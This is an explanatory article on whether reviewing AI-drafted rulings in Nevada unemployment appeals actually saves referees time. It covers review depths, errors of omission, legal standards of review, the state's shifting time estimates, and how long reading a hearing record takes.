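# Whether checking AI-drafted rulings saves adjudicators time

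## What does an adjudicator have to check in a ruling drafted by AI?

When a government agency refuses someone unemployment pay or a similar benefit, that person can usually appeal. An adjudicator then holds a hearing or reads the papers, decides who is right, and issues a written ruling with reasons. The adjudicator's official title varies from place to place, and in Nevada's unemployment appeals it is "referee". Some agencies now use a language model, an AI system that produces text, to write the ruling from the hearing record, which is the recording or transcript of the hearing and the documents put in evidence. The resulting AI-drafted ruling is a complete decision with findings, law and outcome, which the adjudicator checks and signs.

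Agencies expect AI drafting to save a great deal of time, but critics say it does so only when the adjudicator barely checks the draft. Deciding who is right requires knowing what the check involves. Nevada is a useful example because its Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation contracted with Google in 2024 for a system that drafts rulings in unemployment appeals.

### An appeal without AI

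Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job for missing a shift, and the state denies her unemployment benefits because it regards the absence as misconduct. She has 11 days to appeal. The Nevada Employment Security Division's *Appeals Handbook* (2018) describes the hearing that follows an appeal. A referee hears evidence from the worker and her former employer, often by telephone. The referee explains the issues, questions the witnesses, lets each side cross-examine the other, and marks the exhibits. Hearsay is admissible, and the referee decides how much weight it deserves. The referee also records the whole hearing, but usually nobody transcribes it. *Chapter 612* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state's unemployment compensation law, requires a transcript only if someone seeks further review.

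The referee writes the ruling with notes, exhibits, a fresh memory of the hearing and a recording to check if a detail matters. The referee must first find the facts, which means deciding whom to believe where the two accounts conflict. The referee may compare testimony with a witness's earlier statements or conduct. If nothing favors either side, the side with the burden of proof loses. In a misconduct case that is the employer, as Nevada Lawyer's *Unemployment Insurance Primer* (2021) explains, and an absence generally counts as misconduct only if the worker willfully violated or disregarded a reasonable policy, or failed to give appropriate notice.

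The referee then applies the law to the facts and affirms, modifies or reverses the agency's decision. The Nevada statute *NRS 233B.125* requires the written ruling to state findings of fact and conclusions of law separately, and to base the findings on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely true than not). Some of the deciding probably happens during the writing, because a referee who writes "the claimant called before her shift" has to decide whether she did.

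### The same appeal with AI

The hearing itself doesn't change. Afterwards, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool takes in the transcript and documents, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages, and uses them to draft a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. Engineers call this use of retrieved passages retrieval-augmented generation. The referee signs the decision if they agree with it and revises it if they don't, in which case the department investigates the discrepancy.

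| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the hearing and question witnesses | Referee | Referee |
| Make a transcript | Only on further review | Every case |
| Find the relevant law | Referee | Tool; referee confirms |
| Decide whom to believe | Referee | Tool proposes; referee decides |
| Write findings, reasons and outcome | Referee | Tool |
| Compare the draft with the record | No such step | Referee |
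| Correct the draft and look into disagreements | No such step | Referee and department |
| Sign | Referee | Referee |

The AI tool writes the draft and does most of the legal lookup, but the adjudicator now has to compare the draft with the evidence. The transcript can also contain mistakes. If the software transcribes "didn't" as "did", the draft may repeat the error.

Findings about whom to believe are awkward to check. A transcript records a witness's words but not the long pause before them. If a draft ruling includes a finding that the supervisor was more credible than the worker, it has settled a question that the law leaves to the referee, who heard them both. The referee can reject that finding, but their own assessment now starts from it.

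### Two kinds of error, three depths of review

Here is a short invented draft for the warehouse worker's case.

> The claimant did not report for her 8 a.m. shift on March 3. The employer's policy requires staff to call in before a shift starts. The supervisor testified that the claimant did not call. The claimant admitted receiving a written warning in January for the same conduct. Her absence without appropriate notice was misconduct. The referee affirms the denial of benefits.

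Suppose the recording shows that the supervisor brought up the January warning and the worker said she never got one. Then "admitted" is false. This is an error of commission, where the draft includes something false or unsupported. Suppose also that page 14 of the worker's exhibits is a phone bill showing a four-minute call to the supervisor's number at 7:10 that morning, and that she pointed to it at the hearing, but the draft doesn't mention it. This is an error of omission, where the draft leaves out a material fact, argument or rule. The omission is more serious here because the outcome depends on whether she gave notice.

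*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, draws the same distinction for legal drafting in general. A reviewer can check an error of commission against a source. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so Williams concludes that a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for appeals, because a referee who heard the worker talk about her phone bill may remember it.

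Nevada's tool made both kinds of error when the state tried it on old appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the appeal documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems.

How much of this a reviewer catches depends on how deep the review goes. Three depths are worth keeping apart:

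- A **read-through** means reading the draft for sense and plausibility without opening the record. The draft above would pass. It is coherent, it applies the right legal test, and the outcome follows from the findings. Only a referee's memory of the hearing could raise a doubt.
- A **spot check** means comparing some of the draft's statements with their sources. A referee who picks two of the seven sentences at random has a two-in-seven chance of landing on the false one. A sensible referee would not pick at random, and would go to the sentence that decides the case, the one about the supervisor's testimony. But that sentence is accurate. The supervisor did testify that she never called, so the draft passes again and the phone bill stays on page 14.
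- A **full check** means comparing every factual and legal statement with its source, and then looking in the record for what the draft left out. Only this review is designed to find both errors, though a tired reader can still miss one.

### What the signature stands for

The classic American statement of what a deciding official owes the parties is Chief Justice Hughes's rule in *Morgan v. United States* (1936): "The one who decides must hear." The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agencies sued, alleging that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to the department's employees. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not received the "full hearing" that the statute required.

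The Court used "hear" to mean that the official must personally "consider and appraise the evidence" behind the findings. It allowed an examiner to take the testimony and subordinates to sift and analyze it, and it had no objection to written argument. On that reading, an AI draft is no worse in principle than a memo from an assistant, so long as the person who signs has actually considered and appraised the evidence. The Secretary's order recited "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court said such recitals cannot be conclusive, because officials could then meet the law's conditions by mere assertion. Two years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the justices held the order void for lack of a full hearing.

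*Morgan* interprets a federal statute about stockyards, so it does not settle what a Nevada referee must do with an AI draft, but Nevada has a similar rule. If the referee who presided becomes unavailable, *Section 612.235* of the Nevada Administrative Code lets a colleague who was not at the hearing issue the decision, provided that the colleague listens to the tape or reads the transcript, not just a summary.

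New York gives the most direct advice on AI. An appendix to the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) requires judges to review everything an AI tool generates for legal accuracy and factual reliability. They may not rely on an AI tool to confirm that a cited case exists. Judges may use approved tools to help draft or edit, but they may not delegate the decision and "remain solely responsible for the content".

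The line between drafting and judgment is hard to apply to findings of fact, because writing them involves both. Writing that a worker "admitted" receiving a warning characterizes her testimony, and a judge who leaves that sentence in adopts the characterization, perhaps without noticing. The New York advice also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a judge could do either a spot check or a full check and believe in good faith that it complied.

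### Why errors of fact are the hardest to undo

When an unemployment case reaches a Nevada district court, the court can look afresh at whether the referee got the law right, but it can rule only on questions of law. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, the Board of Review's findings of fact are conclusive "if supported by evidence and in the absence of fraud". The Board, a three-member panel between the referee and the court, can change a referee's findings. But it can also decline to take the case if the referee upheld the agency's original decision, as in the warehouse worker's case. If the Board declines, the referee's findings of fact are in practice final.

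Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court may be unable to overturn a decision that rests on a fact the AI made up. This is probably too pessimistic for a pure invention, because a fact with no basis in the record is not "supported by evidence".

A Nevada case that did not involve AI shows the kinds of error an adjudicator has to check for. According to *Taylor v. The State of Nevada Employment Security Division*, a February 2025 order by the Nevada Court of Appeals published on FindLaw, a wage form for $122.31 led the agency to doubt who John Taylor's last employer was. Taylor testified that the form was a mistake and submitted excerpts of emails in which the company appeared to accept this. At the hearing, the referee dismissed the emails because none expressly acknowledged the error. In the written ruling issued the next day, the referee stated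 that Taylor had testified without supporting evidence and required "clear and convincing" proof, although the law requires only a preponderance. The Board declined to review the case, and the district court upheld the ruling. The Court of Appeals reversed on both the law and the facts, two years after the hearing and more than four years after the agency first refused the claim.

So referees make such errors without AI, and courts sometimes correct them. Carmona's worry has more force for findings that are wrong but have some evidence behind them. In the invented case, the supervisor did testify that the worker never called. The Court of Appeals explained in Taylor's case that judges ask whether a reasonable person could find the evidence adequate, and if so, they do not reweigh it. A court could well uphold the finding on the supervisor's testimony, despite the phone bill.

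As the justices in *Morgan* recognized, courts treat an official's findings as conclusive because they assume the official considered the evidence and reached the findings conscientiously. If a referee signs a ruling after only reading the draft, that assumption may be false, but the court will usually defer anyway.

### Can the person who heard the case check it quickly?

One argument for a quick check is that the referee already knows the case. The referee ran the hearing, asked many of the questions and marked the exhibits, and may well have decided the outcome before the call ended. Rather than reconstruct the case from the draft, the referee can compare the draft with that decision, and would notice if it said a party "admitted" something the party had denied at the hearing. Judges who adopted AI early describe a similar approach. In interviews covered by Law360's *Judges Using AI For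 Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, several compared the tool to a judicial intern, to whom they "delegate" only questions whose general answer they already know. If referees work this way, the tool mostly saves them typing, and less typing does not weaken the claimant's protection.

Morgan Shah, director of community engagement at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that the hoped-for saving "only happens if the review is very cursory" and that someone who reviews properly is "really not saving that much time". Working conditions in Nevada lend this some support. Referees have several hearings scheduled each day and up to 30 days to issue a ruling, so they may have heard dozens of other cases by the time they review a draft. If the draft omits something the referee has forgotten, the referee may not notice. Catching such omissions means going back to the recording and the exhibits, and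 going through those carefully was already a large part of writing a ruling. A department spokesperson said the human review takes 10 to 30 minutes, which may or may not be enough time for that.

The disagreement is largely about how far a referee's memory can replace the record. The quick check looks most plausible when the case is simple and the draft arrives the same afternoon, and much less so after three weeks and 80 pages of exhibits. It cannot work if the referee who signs did not preside, because that referee has no memory of the hearing to check the draft against. Under Nevada's existing rule, that referee would have to go through the whole tape or transcript before issuing the decision. Gizmodo reported only that "at least one" referee would review each recommendation, which leaves open whether the reviewer would be the one who presided.

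## What time savings have agencies claimed, and do the figures agree?

Nevada's employment department gave out several sets of time figures for its drafting tool between June 2024 and March 2026. They are less consistent than they look, because the "five minutes" that appears in most of them doesn't always cover the same work, and the department's estimate of the checking time rose several-fold. All the figures seem to date from before referees used the tool on live appeals.

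### Nevada's figures in date order

The first public figures appeared in June 2024, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Carl Stanfield, who ran the department's information technology, said that an employee needed three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, while the AI could issue one within five minutes. He called the time saving "pretty phenomenal." An employee would still have to check the AI's work, but the article gave no estimate of how long that would take.

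The five-minute figure originally described the software's running time, but later reports applied it to more of the work. In September, Gizmodo reported officials as saying that the tool would cut the time referees take to write a determination from several hours to five minutes "in some cases". A month later, Fordham IPLJ (2024), a law journal, put the whole "ruling process" at five minutes, down from three hours.

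In May 2025, Stanfield gave a fuller breakdown in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The AI took two minutes to produce a decision, and the referee could spend another three to five minutes checking it. Without AI, a very simple ruling took 15 minutes to write, and one with multiple witnesses and exhibits could take up to a day. The state estimated that the tool had made the process four times faster.

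Also in 2025, the department entered the tool for an award from NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs. Its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, claims that decisions that used to take "days or even weeks" could now be ready for final review in minutes, and that turnaround time fell by "up to 75%".

By March 2026 the department's account was more modest. The Nevada Independent reported that the tool could issue a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for the process without AI. The launch was still weeks away.

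| When | Ruling without AI | AI draft | Referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | No figure |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 2025 award entry | Days or weeks | Minutes | No figure |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

### Whose five minutes?

The five-minute figures from June 2024 and March 2026 cover only the time the software needed to produce a draft. Stanfield's five-minute figure from May 2025 also includes checking, with two minutes for the draft and three for the check, though the upper end of the estimate was seven minutes in total. Adding drafting and checking time in the March 2026 estimates gives 15 to 35 minutes.

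The referee doesn't have to wait while the software drafts a ruling. They can open the next file or hold the next hearing. The department could also run all of a day's drafts overnight, and then it would hardly matter whether each took five minutes or an hour. Whether the referee saves time depends mostly on how long the check takes, and the department had no public figure for that in 2024.

The checking estimate then grew three- to sixfold in ten months, and the department doesn't seem to have explained why. Stanfield may have had simple cases in mind in 2025, or may have been giving a technologist's impression of referees' work. Testing the tool on old appeals may also have raised the estimate, since seeing its mistakes would give a department good reason to allow more than five minutes for review.

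### "Four times faster" and "up to 75%"

The two claims from 2025, that the process became four times faster and that it took 75% less time, are probably the same claim, since a process that becomes four times faster takes a quarter of the time. But a 75% reduction doesn't fit the minutes Stanfield gave in the same interview.

If a ruling used to take three hours, a 75% cut would leave 45 minutes, while a cut to between five and seven minutes would make the process roughly 26 to 36 times faster. Five to seven minutes is a quarter of 20 to 28 minutes, so Stanfield's figures would be consistent if a typical ruling took less than half an hour to write. The tool would then save about 15 to 20 minutes per case, which is useful but far less than three hours.

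The other way to reconcile the numbers is to keep the three-hour figure and drop the five-minute one. Forty-five minutes per ruling would leave about 40 minutes for checking and correcting the draft, a little more than the department allowed in March 2026. This seems fairly realistic for a complicated case, and it may be what somebody at the department observed.

The award entry doesn't make clear what fell by up to 75%. Nevada DETR applied the figure to "response time" in one place and "decision turnaround time" in another, and elsewhere called the headline achievement a reduction in "case preparation time". Turnaround time would normally include the days a case spends in a queue, while preparation time might not. The percentage also doesn't match the entry's description of a change from days or weeks to minutes, since cutting even one eight-hour day to ten minutes would be a 98% reduction.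 The department gave no baseline, number of cases or method, and "up to" suggests that 75% was the best result rather than the usual one. "Ready for final review" also means that the measured time ended before the referee started checking.

The 2025 figures most likely came from tests or estimates, not from rulings that claimants received. Both accounts describe a tool in everyday use, and Stanfield said that hours of work "now takes five minutes". But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals because it was less accurate than officials wanted.

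A test on old appeals is a poor guide to how long checking takes. The tester can compare the draft with the ruling a referee wrote, which is much quicker than comparing it with the hearing record. A mistake in the test also harms no claimant, so the tester has less reason to be careful.

### Did the tool clear the backlog?

According to Route Fifty, Nevada's appeals backlog was "pretty much caught up now" because of the project, but the dates don't fit that explanation. If the project did clear the backlog, that would be better evidence than any estimate of minutes saved, because a backlog can be counted.

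KTNV's *DETR director says agency still dealing with thousands of appeals* put the backlog at over 40,000 in January 2023, when Christopher Sewell became director. In June 2024 it was a little over 10,000, including about 1,500 from the pandemic. Sewell told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 remained by September 2024. The state had signed the Google contract the month before, and Fortune (2024) reported that it expected to start using the AI "in the coming months". The backlog therefore shrank by more than 35,000 cases in about 20 months without the tool.

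A fall in new appeals probably explains a good part of this. At the height of the pandemic, Nevada received 200,000 unemployment claims a week, ten times the normal number. Once claims fell, referees could work through the backlog of appeals.

Washington State had a backlog of almost the same size, and its plans suggest that saving minutes per case clears a backlog slowly. *Brief Adjudicative Proceedings*, the Washington Employment Security Department's notice of a shorter appeal procedure, reports 40,947 pending appeals at the end of 2021. Officials expected the new procedure, which did not involve AI, to save 30 to 60 minutes per case and close an additional 130 to 260 appeals a week. At that rate, the additional closures alone would take between three and six years to clear the backlog. Washington's figure was also a forecast, and it does not measure checking time because there was no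 AI draft to check. But it makes it hard to believe that a similar saving per case could have removed 35,000 appeals in Nevada in under two years, even if the tool had been running.

In its award entry, Nevada DETR also cited "external validation from the Department of Justice" as "objective proof" of better performance, and reported that it consistently exceeded "DOJ Timeliness Benchmarks". It almost certainly meant the Department of Labor, which sets the timeliness targets for unemployment appeals. California's appeals board, for example, measures itself against a Labor Department target of a 30-day average, according to Citizen Portal's *CUIAB reports case age reduction and honors retiring assistant chief Hugh Harrison*.

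The argument still fails with the name corrected. The federal targets are based on how many days a case stays open, and most of those days can pass before the hearing. A state that clears 35,000 old appeals will do much better on these targets, whether people or AI draft the rulings.

### What the March 2026 figures imply

The March 2026 estimates are the most useful because they include a range for checking time that looks realistic. The table below subtracts the checking time from the time a ruling would take without AI. The first number in each cell assumes a 10-minute check, and the second assumes a 30-minute check. A minus sign means the referee loses time.

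| Ruling without AI | Minutes saved if the referee does other work during drafting | Minutes saved if the referee waits five minutes for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 to −20 | −5 to −25 |
| 15 minutes | 5 to −15 | 0 to −20 |
| 1 hour | 50 to 30 | 45 to 25 |
| 3 hours | 170 to 150 | 165 to 145 |

A referee who waits for the draft saves no time on a 15-minute ruling with the shortest check and loses 20 minutes with the longest. On a three-hour ruling, the referee saves well over two hours with either check. Simple cases would presumably get the shorter checks, so the losses on them are probably small. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant in Las Vegas, made a similar argument in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent. He accepted that the tool could bring a "meaningful improvement" in complex appeals but thought the gain in simple ones "shrinks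 to almost nothing".

The overall saving depends on how many rulings are long. If rulings take three hours to write on average, the department is clearly right that AI drafting saves time, because even with a 30-minute check on every case the average saving would be two and a half hours. But the three-hour average is hard to reconcile with the referees' schedule. They have several hearings a day, and three hearings would leave a referee with nine hours of writing. Perhaps many hearings fall through, or referees set aside other days for writing. The three-hour average may also be too high.

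Suppose the average is right, and that half of all rulings take 30 minutes while the other half take five and a half hours. With a 30-minute check, the referee saves nothing on the short rulings and five hours on each long one. The entire saving then comes from cases with many witnesses and thick exhibits, where half an hour is least likely to be enough for a full check. If a full check of a long case took three hours, the saving on it would fall by half.

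### What does 90 percent correct mean for the referee?

Google's contract required the tool's decisions to be correct in 90% of cases, as judged by state workers. The Nevada Independent reported that the state wanted the actual rate to be slightly higher. Sewell admitted that getting the tool to that standard took longer than the department had expected. The project's cost also grew, from the $1 million contract of 2024 to $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by March 2026.

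At exactly 90%, a referee would have to reject one draft in ten. Rewriting those from scratch would add a tenth of the unaided writing time to the average case, or 18 minutes if rulings take three hours to write. With a 30-minute check of each draft, the referee would still save more than two hours per case on average, so rewriting bad drafts doesn't threaten the saving on long cases.

The referee doesn't know in advance which of the ten drafts is the bad one, so all ten need a check that would catch it. Nine of those checks will end with the referee signing the draft. This high success rate can make the checking feel pointless, but it doesn't reduce the time it takes.

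What the state workers counted as correct also matters. If they mainly checked whether the tool reached the right outcome, a draft could pass with a false finding or an important exhibit missing, and more than one in ten drafts would need changes. Gizmodo cited a study by Yale and Stanford researchers that counted these problems separately in commercial legal research tools. The tools gave incorrect or misleading answers 17 to 33 percent of the time and incomplete ones 18 to 63 percent of the time. Those rates are from 2024 or earlier and today's models are much better, so they aren't a forecast for Nevada, but they illustrate how a threshold for correct answers can miss many incomplete ones.

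Some of the work would fall on people other than the referee. Officials said two state workers would be involved in the process, and Stanfield described a committee that would meet weekly during the tool's development and quarterly after launch to look for hallucinations and bias. None of the published time figures appear to include this work.

### "They were there"

In September 2024, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued that only a cursory review saves much time, and worried about an environment in which "people are sort of being encouraged to take a shortcut". The department had not yet said how long it expected a check to take.

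The figure Stanfield gave, three to five minutes, supported Shah's suspicion. That is enough time to read a short ruling once and perhaps look up a statute, which is at most a very light spot check. Stanfield's defense, in the interview with Route Fifty, was that the referees had attended the hearing and so "know what they're looking for".

Stanfield undercut this defense in the same interview, explaining that rulings take so long without AI because a hearing can last up to five hours and produce "a lot of transcripts that the referee will have to go back through". If referees who attended the hearing can't write the ruling without going back to the record, it's not obvious why their memory should be good enough to check an AI draft.

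Recognizing a mistake is often easier than recalling the testimony, which counts in the tool's favor. A referee who can't reconstruct the order in which a witness described events might still notice at once that the draft has it backwards. Legal references are also quicker to confirm than to find, and Stanfield expected much of the benefit to come from this. Errors of omission are harder to catch this way because they give the referee nothing to recognize.

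The later estimate of 10 to 30 minutes supports part of Shah's point. It also makes Shah's broader claim look too strong for long rulings, if 30 minutes is enough to review one properly. If a proper review takes several hours, Shah is right about long rulings too.

Other critics were more concerned that referees would spend less time checking once the tool was in use. State Senator Skip Daly doubted the efficiency gains if humans still had to review the AI's work, but he also expected the review to weaken: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Michele Evermore, a former U.S. Department of Labor official, worried about referees who only have to tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog. That pressure should be lower now that the backlog has mostly gone. Driscoll expected pressure regardless, because a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes "the bottleneck"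 in a process designed for speed.

Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, was more positive. Perez called the system a notable step forward that could be worthwhile if claimants got paid faster, the department watched for hallucinations, and referees had the time and support to review cases thoroughly. Shah could accept that last condition without changing position, since the disagreement is about how much time the system would still save with thorough review.

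The department doesn't appear to have announced a launch date or published times from live cases since March 2026. Driscoll's column from that spring describes the tool as already rolled out, but it relies on the department's earlier estimates rather than new measurements. There is no public information on whether Nevada's referees now spend five minutes or 30 on a check.

### Rotterdam, where the judges decided first

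Few other agencies have published time figures for a tool that drafts rulings. The British Home Office measured time savings in its asylum pilots, but those tools summarize interviews and find policy information for caseworkers rather than write the decision.

The Rotterdam District Court in the Netherlands came closer to Nevada's idea in 2025, when it used AI to help write part of a criminal judgment. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported that the AI helped to structure and word the reasons for the sentence but played no part in deciding the case or weighing the considerations. Judges and a court lawyer then reviewed its suggestions thoroughly and changed them where necessary.

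The judges were enthusiastic about the efficiency, but the court gave no time figure, either including or excluding the checking. Their enthusiasm is some evidence of time savings, because they had done the checking themselves and presumably had it in mind. But the evidence is weak, since it concerns a single judgment and people can easily misjudge how much time a new tool saves them.

Rotterdam's drafts should be quicker to check than Nevada's. Judges in Rotterdam have already settled on a sentence and their reasons for it, so they can compare the draft with their own conclusions and should notice if a reason is missing. In Nevada, the tool also proposes the findings and the outcome, so the referee has to test them against the evidence. However, the Rotterdam method can save less time, because the judges still make every decision and the AI helps with only one part of the text.

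The court kept privacy-sensitive information out of the AI system, which may have required extra preparation. Partly for that reason, the judges considered public AI tools only partly suitable and were thinking about a closed internal system. The Dutch judiciary has since introduced its own, RechtspraakGPT, which Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026) said in *AI en rechtspraak* had recently come into use as of June 2026. An internal system could take in the case file itself, so staff would not have to remove personal details, but judges would have more AI-written text to compare with the file.

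## How long would a full check against the hearing record take?

Reading the transcript takes about 38 minutes for a one-hour hearing and more than three hours for a five-hour hearing. These figures are the length of the hearing multiplied by the speed at which people talk and divided by the speed at which they read. A full check would take longer, because the adjudicator also has to go through the exhibits and compare everything with the draft.

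### Talking speed, reading speed and the length of a hearing

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, so they would need 30 to 51 minutes to read the transcript of the one-hour hearing. People read fiction slightly faster, at 260 words per minute, because its words are shorter. A transcript full of "yes" and "I told him" may be closer to fiction, but that would save only about three minutes.

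An estimate of 150 words per minute is conservative for speech. Audiobook narrators read at 140 to 180. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, analyzed thousands of recorded calls and found that two strangers produced 193 words per minute between them. A telephone hearing is also a conversation among strangers, but the referee spends part of it swearing in witnesses, describing exhibits and waiting for people to find the right page. If a hearing ran at 193 words per minute, an hour of it would take 49 minutes to read.

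Most unemployment hearings are fairly short. According to the Alaska Department of Labor's *Appeals FAQs*, a typical hearing lasts 30 to 45 minutes, though the state allots an hour and a half for most. Minnesota Unemployment Insurance tells parties to expect about an hour. Colorado's labor department schedules some officers for 12 single-party hearings in a four-hour morning, or 20 minutes each, according to its reply to a records request posted on the public-records site MuckRock. Some hearings are much longer, such as the five-hour ones that Nevada's Carl Stanfield mentioned.

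The table below shows how much of the hearing transcript a referee could read within Nevada's stated checking time of 10 to 30 minutes. It assumes that the referee first spends five minutes on the draft, enough to read a short ruling of about 1,200 words once, and spends the rest of the time on the transcript.

| Length of hearing | Words in transcript | Time to read it all | Share read in a 10-minute check | Share read in a 30-minute check |
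|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3,000 | 13 minutes | 40% | All |
| 45 minutes | 6,750 | 28 minutes | 18% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 9,000 | 38 minutes | 13% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 18,000 | 1 hour 16 minutes | 7% | 33% |
| 5 hours | 45,000 | 3 hours 9 minutes | 3% | 13% |

So 30 minutes is enough for a serious check of a typical Alaska hearing, provided there are few exhibits. In a five-hour hearing, the same 30 minutes would cover about an eighth of the testimony, and probably less because the ruling would be longer than 1,200 words.

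Listening to the recording might not take much longer than reading the transcript. The studies cited in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a journal article on reading and listening rates, found that people understand speech well at up to 275 words per minute. At that speed, an hour of testimony spoken at 150 words per minute takes 33 minutes. The referee would also hear the pauses, and would hear "didn't" where the software typed "did". But testimony may be harder to follow than other speech when sped up. Brysbaert describes an experiment in which any increase in speed reduced how much listeners understood of a formal lecture.

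Unemployment agencies already do something close to a full check on a small sample of rulings. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Handbook for Measuring Unemployment Insurance Lower Authority Appeals Quality* (2011), each state evaluates 20 or 40 randomly chosen cases a quarter. The evaluator listens to the recording, examines the exhibits, reads the ruling and scores the case on 31 criteria. If the recording is played at normal speed, this takes longer than the hearing did. The evaluation covers more than the ruling, since 23 of the criteria concern how the officer ran the hearing. Evaluators must note how many minutes each case took, so every state should have records that could test the estimates above.

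### Long cases get the thinnest check

AI saves the most writing in cases with long hearings and many exhibits, and these are the cases in which a 10- to 30-minute check covers the least. A full check could still leave part of that saving. For a five-hour hearing with 80 pages of exhibits, reading the transcript, the exhibits at a minute per page, and the draft once would take about four and a half hours, if the referee can tick off the draft's statements along the way. Stanfield said that such a ruling could take up to a day to write without AI. If that means eight hours, the referee would still save about three and a half hours, minus the time for corrections, while a 30-minute check would appear to save seven and a half hours.

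In simple cases the result is reversed. If a ruling takes 15 minutes to write and the hearing lasted an hour, a full check takes almost three times as long as writing the ruling. That comparison is questionable, though, because a referee who writes a ruling in 15 minutes can't have first spent 38 minutes rereading the testimony.

### Why omissions take longer to find than false statements

To check a statement in the draft, the referee looks for the passage it came from. The draft ruling in the warehouse worker's case said she "admitted" receiving a warning, so the referee finds the part of the hearing about the warning and reads a few lines to see whether she did. If each statement takes a minute, a draft with 40 statements takes 40 minutes. A longer hearing adds time only by making passages harder to find.

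To find omissions, the referee has to start from the record, so the time needed grows with the length of the record rather than the draft. The referee also can't safely stop early, because even if the first 79 pages of exhibits contain nothing important that the draft left out, an important omission such as the phone bill could be on page 80.

Most of the draft's omissions are appropriate. The Department of Labor advises officers to include the essential points and omit nonessential detail, and even for a one-hour hearing, a 1,200-word ruling has to leave out most of what people said. For a five-hour hearing, a ruling of that length is less than 3% as long as the transcript. A referee checking for omissions therefore has to decide whether each missing item could have changed the outcome, which takes much of the same thinking as writing a ruling.

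Williams goes further and argues that reviewing the output can't satisfy a duty of careful review "even in principle". The argument is even stronger for omissions of law, because a missing precedent isn't in the hearing record and a referee could read every page without finding it. Williams mentions a New York judge's complaint that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. Such omissions may be less of a problem in unemployment appeals than in general litigation, since the same few rules on misconduct and quitting come up every week and an experienced referee knows them.

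Williams's argument omits a shortcut for checking facts. The referee knows what will decide the case. If that is whether the worker gave notice, the referee can look for every mention of a call and open any phone records. The psychologist Ronald Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, estimated that people scan a text for particular words at about 650 words per minute. At that rate, scanning the one-hour transcript would take 14 minutes. A computer search takes seconds. But either method finds only the kinds of omission that the referee thought to look for. If the worker had mentioned in passing that her supervisor had swapped her shift, a search for "call" might well miss it.

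### How much can memory replace?

How much a referee's memory of the hearing is worth depends on what the draft got wrong and how long ago the hearing was.

People generally lose the exact wording of what they hear within minutes and keep the gist for much longer. The gist is enough to notice that a draft has the wrong party winning an argument or describes a resignation when everybody was discussing a dismissal. It is less reliable for telling "I got a warning" from "they say I got a warning", and a finding can depend on that difference. There doesn't seem to be a study of how well hearing officers remember testimony after days or weeks, so nobody can say with much confidence when a referee's memory becomes too weak to rely on.

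Hearing officers could need to replay the recording to check a draft fairly soon after the hearing. Colorado's full-time officers have 32 hours of hearings scheduled each week, so an officer who waits three weeks to check a draft could have sat through nearly 100 hours of other people's testimony, much of it about similar absences and similar warnings. The Department of Labor also warns that evaluators who are interrupted mid-case frequently have to listen to the recording again. Their task is harder than an officer's, because they did not take part in the hearing and have to score it in detail, but their interruption might last only an hour.

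Notes don't fade as memory does, and the referee wrote them before seeing the draft, so they can reveal omissions that reading the draft alone would not. Comparing a page or two of notes with a short ruling takes a few minutes, and it is probably the most useful quick check for the time it takes. But notes record only what seemed important during the hearing. If the referee didn't see the point of the phone bill when the worker held it up, it may be missing from both the notes and the draft.

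An official who wasn't at the hearing also can't rely on memory. Wisconsin's Labor and Industry Review Commission decides cases afresh on evidence that another judge heard, and according to its *LIRC Biennial Report 2019-2021* (2021), it examines the entire record to do so.

### Adjudicators without AI don't reread everything either

The evidence suggests that referees working without AI write many of their rulings from notes and memory, so it would be unfair to demand a full check of every AI draft and then compare the time with theirs.

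If Colorado's officers work a 40-hour week, their 32 hours of hearings leave eight hours for writing rulings and everything else, or 15 minutes per hour of testimony. Reading the transcripts of those hearings would take about 20 hours, so these officers can't be going back through more than a small part of the record. In Nevada, Stanfield told Route Fifty that referees had to go back through a lot of transcripts after a long hearing, but didn't say how much they reread. The Department of Labor advises officers to make "a careful review of the evidence" before they start writing, but doesn't say that this means going through the whole hearing again.

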